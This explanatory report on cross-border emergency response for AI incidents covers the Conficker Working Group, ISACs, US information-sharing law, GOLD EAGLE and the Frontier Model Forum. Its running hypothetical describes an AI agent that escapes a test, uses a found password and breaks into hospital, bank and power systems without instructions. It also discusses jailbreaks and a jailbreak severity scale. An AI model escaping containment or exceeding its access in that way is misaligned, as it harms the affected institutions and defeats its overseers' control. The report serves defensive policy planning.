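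Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads between computers without anyone's help. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched on 23 October 2008, about four weeks before the worm appeared. On 20 November, about 3,000 infected machines an hour were probing a monitoring network run by the research institute SRI International, and by nine the next morning there were 115,000 an hour. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked Microsoft's patch in January 2009.

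The security company F-Secure estimated that the worm had infected 15 million machines at its peak. Others thought that was too high, but nearly everyone agreed on more than five million. The worm infected computers in the British, French and German armed forces, as well as some hospital equipment.

Each day, an infected machine used a formula to generate 250 domain names and tried to contact them for new instructions. The worm's author, who knew the formula, could take command of millions of computers by registering just one of those names.

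Researchers analyzed the worm's code and found the formula that generated its domain names, so they could work out each day's names in advance. If they registered every name first, the worm's author would have nowhere to leave instructions. The security firm FireEye had tried this against Srizbi, an earlier network of hijacked computers, but after about two weeks the firm could no longer pay for the registrations and the criminals regained control.

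#### Blocking the names

To avoid that outcome, the researchers needed help from the registries, which keep the master list of domain names for each ending, such as .com. In late January 2009, T.J. Campana of Microsoft contacted Rodney Joffe of Neustar, which ran .biz. Joffe asked ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, to waive its fees. ICANN agreed, though it said it had never received such a request before.

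Verisign, Neustar and Afilias together ran all five domain endings that the first version of the worm used. The second version added three country endings, including China's .cn. The Chinese authorities agreed to help soon after a public holiday, and some analysts believed they took over domain names that other people already owned without checking them first.

By 12 February 2009, when the Conficker Working Group announced its existence, it had registered every domain name the worm would try over the next ten days. It pointed the names at its own servers, known as sinkholes, which recorded the address of each infected machine that made contact. The group pooled these records at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which rival companies accepted as neutral, though China kept its own records. Data sharing between China and the United States became a source of conflict.

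The author responded with a new version that, from 1 April, would generate 50,000 names a day across more than 100 endings, with each machine trying 500 of them. The group had less than three weeks to enlist registries around the world. ICANN had never coordinated an emergency response with all the country registries and relied on whatever contacts it could find. Some registries wanted a court order before blocking a name that somebody already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Most cooperated. By 1 April the group had blocked all the names, and nothing happened that day.

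In March the group failed to block a few names because of human error (the Rendon Group counts two in one passage and three in another), and more machines fetched the new version, with the total eventually reaching nearly a million.

#### How far it succeeded

All but one of those interviewed said the group had fully or partly succeeded in slowing the worm and preventing a major attack, though this is hard to establish. The new version could also pass instructions directly between infected machines without using a domain name. A week after 1 April, the worm's author used this route to install a fake antivirus program and software for sending spam.

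The author had therefore found a way around the block but used it for something fairly minor, perhaps because the publicity was frightening, or perhaps because there was never a plan for a major attack. The older versions are stronger evidence that the blocking worked. They were on millions of machines and could not use the new route, and apart from the mistakes in March, the blocking kept them cut off from the author.

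The group failed to clean up infected machines. A year after the worm appeared, the older versions were still on between five and 13 million computers. The number of internet addresses with the newer version had fallen from more than a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. One member called the clean-up an "absolute failure", while another thought the group should never have attempted it. Registries could block domain names by working from a few offices, but cleaning the machines meant reaching millions of owners, many of whom used pirated copies of Windows and were less likely to install updates.

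#### How the group worked

About a dozen people made the main decisions by consensus. Most of the early members already knew each other, and one estimated that 80 to 90% of the names would be the same in any similar effort. These ties helped the group start quickly but also kept useful people out. A researcher who joined more than a month late explained that "nobody invited us".

By late March the mailing list had at least 300 members, and some worried that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into smaller teams for tasks such as analysing the worm and registering names. Many members had other full-time jobs and did this work at night and at weekends. They told the Rendon Group that two or three paid staff might have prevented some of the mistakes. Exhaustion was also a problem, because containment lasted nearly a year (ICANN, 2010). Some country registries eventually stopped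 helping against the newer version. One member said there was "no chance" that the security community could have handled two such worms at once.

Members wanted vetted contacts, secure mailing lists and shared tools to be ready beforehand, so that a small group could form around each new threat. No one interviewed recommended a single permanent organisation for every threat. On this evidence, companies need established relationships with each other more than they need a permanent command structure.

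#### What governments did

Police forces from several countries put people on the mailing lists but would not or could not contribute formally. US-CERT joined only in mid-March, more than three months after the worm appeared. Most members who discussed the US government's role said information flowed to the government but not back, and one described its part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge".

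That verdict should be read with some caution, because none of the fifteen people interviewed is listed as a government official. The US government had also funded the SRI research that the group relied on to understand the worm. Chinese authorities were much more directly involved, and their agreement stopped the worm from using .cn domain names.

The members disagreed about what governments should have done. Several thought a leading role for the United States would have politicised cooperation with other countries. They agreed that only the police could arrest the author. Nobody had publicly identified the author by the time the Rendon Group finished its report.

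### Networks for states only

Other contact networks leave companies out. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires each member state to have a contact point available at any hour. According to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, only member states can use this network, and only for law enforcement.

The EU has two networks of its own, which its NIS2 Directive of 2022 governs.

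| Network | Members | Main work | Place of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | Government, company, university and product teams | Sharing warnings and technical help | Members |
| Budapest Convention contact points | States that have joined the treaty | Urgent help with criminal investigations | Receive requests through their own authorities |
| EU CSIRTs Network | National teams and the EU institutions' own team | Technical cooperation between countries | Outside |
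| EU-CyCLONe | National authorities for cyber crises, with the European Commission | Managing large incidents and advising political leaders | Outside |

The states-only networks can do things that FIRST cannot. In Section 2's hypothetical case, police in country C needed records from Provider B, one of three cloud providers that rented servers to a delivery company. If both countries belonged to the Budapest Convention, the police could ask country B's contact point to have the records preserved immediately, so that Provider B did not delete them while the formal request went through. Provider B would then be acting on a legal order rather than deciding for itself whether to help.

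EU-CyCLONe connects technical teams with political leaders. If an AI agent caused a hospital group in one EU country to fail, ministers elsewhere would want to know whether their own hospitals were at risk and whether to warn the public. A company can supply facts for those decisions but has no authority to make them.

Voluntary cooperation also fails when a company does not want to stop. In December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images of real people, including minors, every hour. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, regulators elsewhere opened investigations, and xAI restricted the images only in places where they were illegal. The governments had little trouble finding the company, but they had no way to make it act everywhere at once.

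Just Security proposes a rapid response network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, that would be bound to share data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses borders. It also proposes agreements requiring regulators to act within their own powers when another country warns them. Such a network might have produced a more consistent response to Grok. But 24 hours would be too slow for an agent moving through hospital computers, and the institutes would still have to ask companies to stop it.

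### AI work by response teams in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center published a notice about two "jailbreaks", ways of wording a request so that a chatbot ignores its safety rules, that worked on products from several competing developers. This was close to an ordinary disclosure involving many vendors, but a jailbreak usually cannot be patched as neatly as a software flaw, because users may find new wording after a company blocks the known wording.

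CISA published a guide in January 2025 on how companies and governments can voluntarily share information about security incidents involving AI. In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and NIST issued key practices that also cover how to contain agents that act without instructions.

FIRST's work on AI is mostly discussion and training. Its experts' predictions for 2026 in SecurityBrief US included a call for rules that would require AI developers to follow set standards and encourage them to work with security teams to test their language models continuously. FIRST is also bringing its members' experience to a new United Nations forum on cybersecurity, according to a 2026 post on its social media account, firstdotorg. These activities may help people find each other later, but they don't provide practice in containing a live AI emergency.

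### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The contact lists, the Traffic Light Protocol and the habit of sharing data through a neutral party would all work for AI emergencies with little change. So would the Conficker group's tactic of looking for something that every copy of the threat depends on, which in that case was the domain names. Copies of an agent that uses a hosted model all depend on their connection to the model. An agent that uses an open-weight model is more like later versions of Conficker, which could operate without the domain names.

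Conficker's defenders also had a patch before the worm appeared. An AI developer that finds dangerous behaviour in its model may have no equivalent. Retraining can take weeks and change other aspects of the model's behaviour, so the quick options are to filter requests, go back to an earlier version or withdraw the model. Embargoes fit this situation poorly because they are meant to give vendors time to finish a repair. If no repair is in sight, a longer embargo mostly keeps users from protecting themselves.

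The threat would also be harder to recognise. Every machine with a given version of Conficker ran the same code and calculated the same list of domain names, which gave investigators a signature to search for. An AI agent can write new commands for each system it enters, so two break-ins by the same agent may leave different traces. Responders could still search for the access keys and network addresses it uses, but those can change during an incident.

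Finding out who is responsible may be the hardest part. Each domain name ending has one registry, which ICANN can identify, although in 2009 it lacked some of the registries' emergency phone numbers. An AI agent often has no single organization responsible for it. The developer's product team would probably accept a report about a fault in the model, but might reasonably refuse one about what a customer told an agent to do. The national team making the report would then have to find that customer before it could learn whether anyone was in control of the agent.

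## How do sector information-sharing centres work, and what keeps companies sharing?

A bank that finds an AI agent in its network can call the national response team, but other banks may need the warning just as quickly. Banks therefore run an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which companies in one sector warn each other about threats. The model dates from a 1998 directive by US President Bill Clinton, which asked each critical infrastructure sector to set up such a centre. Other sectors, including electricity, health care, communications, and oil and gas, now have them too.

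### Inside the financial sector's centre

The Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC) is a non-profit founded in 1999. Its member firms pay for it through annual dues, which rise with a firm's exposure to cyber risk, judged by measures such as assets and revenue, according to FS-ISAC's *A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy* (2023). Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, full members are regulated financial firms and their trade associations. Companies that sell security products can join on separate terms but cannot use the members' chat platform or alert app.

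Regulators cannot use the channels either, except for authorised staff who need the information for a purpose such as protecting the regulator's own systems. A bank can therefore describe a break-in to other banks without its supervisor reading the message.

Suppose an AI agent uses stolen passwords to get into customer accounts at a bank in Frankfurt. The bank's security staff post the agent's network addresses and a description of its methods in the alerts app run by FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information-sharing centre. They add a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label, which defaults to TLP:AMBER if they forget. Software checks that the sender is a member, extracts the technical clues and compares them with earlier reports and commercial databases. An analyst assesses the report, and FS-ISAC sends an alert to groups of members chosen by region, interest or level of membership. The alert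 names the bank only if the bank has agreed.

Members can also connect their security systems to an automated feed, so a bank in Toronto could receive the agent's addresses without anyone there reading the alert. Reports that arrive by email take longer because staff process them by hand. FS-ISAC holds regional calls twice a month, and during a crisis it can hold a special call and contact members directly. In its rules, it promises "immediate information" about major incidents but sets no number of hours. FS-ISAC also runs exercises and writes playbooks, but it cannot block an address on a member's network, so each bank has to do that itself.

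FS-ISAC has two liaisons with CISA and two with an industry scheme at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It passes on updates from Europol, the EU's police agency, under a written agreement, and has informal ties with Interpol and with Dutch, Singaporean and Australian cyber agencies. It gives governments a member's information only with that member's explicit permission, and without the member's name. A court can still order anyone who has the information to disclose it. Under the rules, anyone who receives such an order is asked to warn FS-ISAC so that the affected firms can object.

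Central banks and regulators have a separate forum, which FS-ISAC also runs, where they can post anonymously. A private organisation controls the database, so journalists cannot obtain its contents through US freedom-of-information requests. The European financial sector has a similar separation, and the ECB's *CIISI-EU Community Rulebook* admits central banks that take part as operators of financial systems, but not authorities acting as regulators.

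FS-ISAC expanded beyond the United States by admitting foreign firms, without a treaty between governments. According to FS-ISAC, it opened hubs in London and Singapore in 2017, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore backed the Singapore hub. By 2023 its members came from more than 75 countries and had combined assets of $100 trillion. An AI centre could grow this way too, although a government that distrusts American institutions might tell its companies not to join.

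### How many members share, and how many only read

Neither FS-ISAC's rules nor its membership leaflet gives the proportion of members who contribute reports, but some members clearly contribute none. American banks and credit unions with less than $1 billion in assets can choose to receive only critical alerts, and those that choose this take no part in the sharing platforms.

An undated profile of FS-ISAC by the ISAO Standards Organization, which supports information-sharing groups, lists nearly 7,000 member institutions and more than 15,000 users, or about two users per institution. Large banks probably have many more, so a typical small member may have one person who reads the alerts alongside other work.

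FS-ISAC also gives members reasons to contribute. Each region has a committee that sets the official threat level, and a candidate's record of sharing affects whether they get a seat. Reposting public news does not count as a submission unless the member can link it to something that happened at their own firm.

A small bank that reads other banks' reports but shares none does little harm, because another bank will often have seen the same attack. Frontier AI developers cannot fill in for each other as easily, because only the company running a hosted model has the record of what an agent did.

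### Why a company stays silent

A company that reports a break-in takes a risk for other people's benefit. The report might reach the press or a regulator, give customers grounds to sue, or reveal a weakness to competitors. Talking to competitors can also look like collusion. A legal safe harbour reduces these risks by protecting companies that share defined kinds of information.

In the United States, the main safe harbour is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("the 2015 Act" here, to avoid confusion with the agency CISA). The Act covers technical information about cyber threats and defences, whether companies share it with the government or with each other.

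| Fear | Protection under the 2015 Act | Protection under an ISAC's rules |
|---|---|---|
| The public finds out | Freedom-of-information requests cannot reach what companies share with the government | Alerts leave out the company's name, and members cannot publish restricted information |
| A regulator uses the report against the company | Regulators cannot use the shared information in proceedings against it | Regulators have no access to members' channels |
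| Someone sues | The company has a defence against lawsuits over the sharing itself | Members owe each other confidentiality, but a court can order disclosure |
| Competition authorities suspect collusion | Antitrust law does not bar companies from exchanging threat information | Members may not discuss prices, sales or business plans |
| A competitor takes advantage | No direct protection | Members who misuse information can lose their membership |

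According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the Act's protection from lawsuits is stronger when a company shares information through channels that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has designated. The protection covers only the act of sharing, so a hospital could still sue a developer whose AI agent damaged its systems.

Each centre mostly sets its own rules for dealing with competitors among its members. *CI ISAC Operating Rules v6.0* (2026), from an Australian centre that serves several critical sectors, forbids members to take any competitive advantage from what they learn there. Such a rule is hard to enforce, because if a developer reads that a competitor's model has a serious flaw and then wins one of that competitor's customers, nobody can easily prove that the two events are connected.

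Antitrust law could be a bigger obstacle in an AI emergency than it is when banks share addresses used by attackers. Responders may need several inference providers to stop serving a dangerous open-weight model at about the same time. If competing providers agree to do this, the model's developer could accuse them of a group boycott, in which companies collectively refuse to deal with someone.

FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information-sharing centre, avoids antitrust problems by circulating information and letting each member decide how to respond. It bans its staff and committees from recommending a coordinated boycott of any product. Inference providers could likewise share warnings about a dangerous model and decide separately whether to stop serving it, but any provider that kept serving it would undermine the others. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 doesn't permit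 boycotts either, so a joint shutdown would need a government order or a new exemption. The Frontier Model Forum has also had to take antitrust law into account in its sharing agreement.

Leaving out a company's name also protects it less in AI than in finance. A report about "a member bank" is hard to trace among nearly 7,000 financial institutions, but there are few frontier developers, and experts may recognise the model from a technical description of the incident. A centre's staff could rewrite each report in more general terms, but that would remove details other companies need to find the same problem in their own systems.

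The Act also covers only cybersecurity. A stolen password or an agent probing a hospital's servers would probably qualify as a cyber threat, but a developer's discovery that its model had helped someone design a biological weapon probably would not. Yet the filter that Gomez and colleagues designed would escalate such a case internationally straight away.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat information. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the Act's definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share. But he wants Congress to add terms for problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities.

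The 2015 Act also protects companies only under US law. If a US developer warned a hospital group in Germany and included a customer's details, the Act would not protect the developer from a German court or data protection authority. An international network would need matching protections in each country, or at least an agreed list of facts that companies could send abroad without legal advice.

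### The 2015 Act's lapses and extensions

Congress set the 2015 Act to expire after ten years, then renewed it for only a few months at a time. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) gives the dates of the lapses, taken from CISA's guidance.

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
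| To 30 January 2026 | In force under a short extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| To 30 September 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| To 11 December 2026 | In force under a third extension, part of a stopgap funding bill |

Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, will not support a long renewal of the Act unless it includes an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, a dispute that has little to do with cybersecurity. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills that would extend the Act to 2035, including one that would retroactively protect sharing during the first lapse.

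The House of Representatives included another extension to 2035 in its version of the annual defence bill. The provision would also add a definition of AI to the Act, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In July a motion to begin debating the Senate's version received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain.

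In early December, The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* described negotiations over another stopgap funding bill that would last until late March. That bill could extend the Act again, as earlier stopgaps did. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so Paul will lose his chairmanship. That may make a longer renewal easier.

The lapses offer a rough test of how much the safe harbour matters. Companies could still share information while the Act was out of force, but anything new they sent was not protected by it. When the first lapse began, some companies said they would keep sharing and others declined to say whether they would, according to *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

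Daniel later told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing despite the lack of a long extension, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. Thirty-five business associations argued in a letter to Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. Their letter is weaker evidence than Daniel's account because they want the law renewed, whereas he reported little change even though his alliance also benefits from the Act.

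Established members already trust each other and have lawyers who know the rules, so a six-week lapse may not change their habits. AI developers would be newcomers. Experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, for *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. According to Bureaucracy Times, they saw uncertainty about liability as an important reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools.

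Legal protection does not solve every problem with sharing. An earlier GAO review, *Cybersecurity* (2025), found that the Act had improved sharing between companies and government and had led to automated tools for it. But the government's own inspectors had found long-standing barriers. Planned remedies included making it easier to release the unclassified parts of secret warnings and improving the quality and timeliness of the data. Even with legal protection, a company has less reason to keep sending good information if it gets little of use in return.

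### Meetings between companies and the government

The 2015 Act protects information that companies send. Companies and agencies relied on the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which DHS created in 2006, for discussions. US law normally requires committees that advise the government to meet in public and publish their records. CIPAC was exempt, so an oil company could tell officials and other oil companies about a weakness in its pipelines without the discussion becoming public.

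DHS abolished CIPAC in March 2025 as part of a wider purge of advisory councils. In the clearest case of a sector cutting back, oil and gas leaders refused to give the government a cybersecurity working group's findings and cancelled a spring meeting because they no longer knew what they could safely share. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies reports that other sectors also reduced their contact with the government, but does not name them.

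On 1 July 2026 DHS launched the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) to replace CIPAC. Under CIPAC each industry chose its own representatives. Now the director of CISA has the final say over who joins, and ANCHOR-CI also adds regional councils and councils that span several sectors, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). This may let CISA assemble people faster in an emergency, but companies may be less frank with a group that the government selected.

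Accounts differ on whether ANCHOR-CI kept CIPAC's legal protections. FDD says it did. Health-ISAC, the health sector's centre, says in *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* that the founding document omits the liability protection companies valued most. They may mean different protections, since a council can be exempt from public-meeting rules without shielding its members from lawsuits or antitrust claims. Either way, a company's lawyer who read both accounts would probably advise caution. Health-ISAC's security chief, Errol Weiss, has asked the government to address the legal risks that stop companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

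The new structure could still be useful for AI. In February 2026, while CISA was still designing it, agency official Nick Andersen told Cybersecurity Dive that it would allow working groups on particular topics and give a voice to operators that had no clear place under CIPAC. Cloud companies and frontier developers could meet hospitals and power companies in such a group before an emergency, but CISA would have to approve the participants, and they could only hold discussions.

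### The planned centre for AI

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told DHS, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House cyber office to create an AI-ISAC, which would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It would be the first ISAC for a technology, since existing centres each serve an industry or another group of organisations.

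Six months later the centre was still at the planning stage. On 3 February 2026 Andersen said the proposal was "a pre-decisional memo right now" and gave no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were still weighing how to divide its leadership between government and industry. It is unclear whether they have since decided.

Andersen also said the government wanted a design good enough that companies would not feel the need to create a parallel group. A private organisation had already taken the name AI-ISAC in October 2025. It is separate from the centre in the Action Plan and is not a government programme.

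IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that a new centre for AI is unnecessary, because AI is one of many tools attackers use and nobody has created separate centres for phishing or other methods. IT-ISAC already has forums on AI threats, other sectors' centres exchange warnings through a national council, and the government can already send them what it knows. A centre for a single sector can also tailor its advice to that sector's systems. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, because a new centre could draw away members and attention, but duplication is a real problem when the same few security staff have to attend every meeting.

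The argument is strong when criminals use AI to write better phishing emails. A bank needs to recognise the emails, and FS-ISAC can help with that without knowing which model wrote them. The argument is weaker when the AI system itself is the problem. If an AI agent breaks into a bank, a hospital and a power company without being told to, each may report it to a different centre. Those centres may exchange warnings but would still need the developer to connect the three cases and stop the agent.

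Existing centres could cover that gap if developers joined IT-ISAC and accepted a duty to answer other centres' urgent questions. Developers would need to accept the same duty in a new AI-ISAC, and creating the centre would not by itself secure their agreement. Some proposals go further and put government and company analysts together in a fusion centre.

### GOLD EAGLE

The US government moved faster on flaws in ordinary software, which AI models have become good at finding. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for such flaws with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The White House announced the clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it, and companies take part voluntarily, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L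 Gates.

Companies and researchers can now find more flaws with AI than software makers can easily handle, and several of them may find the same flaw. GOLD EAGLE collects the reports, uses AI to remove duplicates and decide which flaws matter most, and coordinates scans to confirm them. It then sends some reports to VINCE, the online platform that the CERT Coordination Center has used since 2020 to connect finders with software makers. Those reports go through ordinary coordinated disclosure.

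The clearinghouse deals with software flaws, and responding to incidents is the job of an emergency team. If the agent in the hospital example had entered through an unknown flaw in the hospital's software, GOLD EAGLE might help the software's maker fix the flaw sooner, which would protect other hospitals, but it would not remove the agent from the servers.

Two weeks after the launch, the government had not yet explained how companies should take part, how it would choose priorities or how it would keep submissions confidential. K&L Gates warned that the 2015 Act might not protect everything sent to GOLD EAGLE. VINCE belongs to a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and a report that goes through a university may not legally count as sharing with the federal government.

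The Justice Department tells prosecutors not to charge independent researchers who look for flaws in good faith, but the policy does not stop a company from suing them, and a later administration could change it.

K&L Gates' account of the launch lists no foreign government among the partners. The White House described the aim as securing "our nation's software and networks" and credited open-source groups and American infrastructure companies. Foreign software makers could still hear about flaws in their own products through VINCE. A foreign response team would probably depend on CISA or the CERT Coordination Center to pass on a warning.

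Foreign companies may also hesitate to submit flaws themselves. The research centre behind VINCE must disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, the Department of War, and K&L Gates notes that this duty could conflict with companies' expectations of confidentiality. The order also had the Treasury consult the National Security Agency, which uses some software flaws for spying and helps fix others. A German company with an unpatched flaw in its hospital software might prefer to tell Germany's national response team first.

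## What does the Frontier Model Forum do, and could it respond to an emergency?

Six of the largest AI companies already warn each other through a private channel run by the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It has the US tax status of a trade association, although it says it does not lobby. Member fees fund it, and members' representatives sit on the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole, according to the Forum's *Our mission*.

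### What members may tell each other

In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Forum had spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It had also tried a simpler form of sharing, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

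The agreement covers three categories of information. The last column applies them to the hospital example.

| Category | What it covers | What the developer could share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Ways of getting round a model's safeguards or corrupting it, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data | Any flaw in the safeguards that let the agent escape |
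| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them, and who may be behind them | Probably nothing, because the agent is attacking a hospital and not a model |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously | The fact that its model can escape a test and use a password it finds |

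The Forum has published the categories but not the agreement, so members may interpret the categories more broadly than this. Sharing is also voluntary, and nothing the Forum has published suggests that members must report anything.

Members may use the information they receive only for the nine purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief. These include detecting threats, training safer models, improving safeguards and looking for weaknesses in a member's own systems. The list also includes incident response, but only in the sense of preparing procedures and countermeasures in advance. A member that received the escaped agent's network addresses could probably add them to its own monitoring, which is another permitted purpose. Warning an outside victim is not on the list, so the developer that sent the addresses would have to do that itself.

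The limits on use help protect the companies legally. They forbid members to exploit what they learn about a rival's safeguards, and they make it harder to accuse members of collusion.

The Forum says its arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. But Chris Meserole told a congressional subcommittee in June that companies need clear guidance on what they can share under antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He also wanted the government to explain when information that companies volunteer might become public. Companies that want a broader exemption may not get one. In September, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

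### Which companies belong

Meserole listed the same six members for Congress in June 2026, and the Forum had announced no others by September. They include the three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also design some of their own AI chips. Nvidia and AMD, the main independent designers of AI chips, are not members. Cloud companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and the model host Hugging Face are not members either.

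To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least a year. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore qualify, but one that only sells chips or stores customers' data probably could not.

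Applicants must also acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing them, and show that their safety reviews can delay or stop a release. They have to support the Forum financially for at least three years. These conditions make sense for a group whose members trust each other with details of their weaknesses, but they suit an emergency network less well, because responders may most need to reach a company with poor safety practices.

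The Forum's channel may also connect the wrong people within its member companies. In its May brief, the Forum says it brings together the teams that build technical solutions to the risks the agreement covers. Those teams can improve a model's safeguards. But if a rented server had to be isolated outside working hours, a cloud provider's security or abuse staff would normally do it, and they may never have heard from the Forum.

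### What sharing has achieved

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum says this helped members make their models safer. It had also used the information-sharing agreement to develop advice and test data for handling "dual-use" prompts, meaning requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology or cybersecurity.

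In May the Forum said the first year's sharing had produced "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, though it did not identify any. It has not said how many warnings members sent, how quickly others acted on them or whether all six contributed. No independent reviewer has published an assessment.

There are good reasons to keep a collection of working jailbreaks secret, and the Forum says some of its resources are too sensitive to publish. But it could, without helping an attacker, release the number of warnings and the typical time before another company fixed the problem. For now, the evidence that the agreement works comes from the companies that signed it and from the Forum, which they fund.

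The Forum has been more open about a scale for rating jailbreaks. It published a draft in November 2026, invited comments until 21 December and advised companies not to rely on the draft yet. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from zero to three, that combine into a rating from low to critical.

| Score | What earns a zero | What earns a three |
|---|---|---|
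| Capability gain | The jailbreak offers nothing beyond what other tools already provide | The model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as if it had no safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one action or target | It works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can automate the attack with little effort |
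| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money or special access | Anyone can look it up |

The scale gives the most weight to capability gain. A jailbreak that only helps someone flood a website with traffic would score zero on this measure, because criminals already sell that service. A shared scale could save time in an emergency, since a company that received a "critical" warning would know to call in its staff at once. But this scale rates jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so it wouldn't cover the hospital example, where the agent escaped without anyone jailbreaking it. Anthropic had proposed a similar scale earlier in the year, when companies had no agreed way to rate jailbreaks.

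People outside the six companies have more trouble getting warnings through. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), researchers who find a jailbreak still have no safe and reliable way to report it to developers. The Forum would be an obvious place to report a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, but only members can use its private channel.

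### Finding companies that copy members' models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have reportedly used the Forum to detect companies that copy their models through distillation, or training on the models' answers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* (April 2026) cites people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models this way.

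This is the clearest public example of members using the Forum against a particular threat. Copying, like other misuse spread across several developers' models, is easier to spot when the developers compare records.

Members have a financial reason to cooperate against copying. One of the newspaper's sources said US officials estimate that it costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost profit. Meserole told Congress that there is also a safety reason, because distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases its model openly, anyone can use those abilities. The safety argument is plausible, but the three companies have not provided evidence of how much Chinese developers' progress depends on copying.

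Even with this much money at stake, the companies limited what they shared because they were unsure what antitrust rules allowed. Copying happens over weeks or months, which gives lawyers time to consider each exchange of information, but in an emergency they would have only hours.

### Could the Forum run an emergency response?

The Forum does not claim to be an emergency service. In the May brief, it leaves the affected developer to lead the response and advises organisations to test their procedures and build relationships before an emergency. But its public accounts of the sharing agreement describe no duty officer, emergency number or joint exercise for its own members.

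Some of this may exist privately. Members' security staff probably know each other, and the Forum has shown that it can find the right researcher at another company. But someone who can pass on a published finding during the working week may not be available if an AI agent escapes at a weekend.

The Forum also has no evident power over its members. Since they run its board, it is very unlikely to be able to order one of them to withdraw a model. It could still respond usefully, as the Conficker Working Group did when it blocked thousands of domain names without authority over anyone. It would help more if members had agreed beforehand what each would do on receiving an urgent request, such as searching its logs for a suspicious access key within two hours.

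In some emergencies, members would not need the Forum. Anthropic, for example, sells its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as its own service. If it had to withdraw a model, it would need all three to act, but it already has contracts and working relationships with them. The Forum could be more useful when the companies involved have no contract with each other, or when nobody yet knows whose model is responsible.

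All six members are headquartered in the United States, but they run data centres and employ people in many other countries, so an agreement between them could have effects abroad. A hospital group or response team in another country would still need its own way to reach them. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it still described this as an aim.

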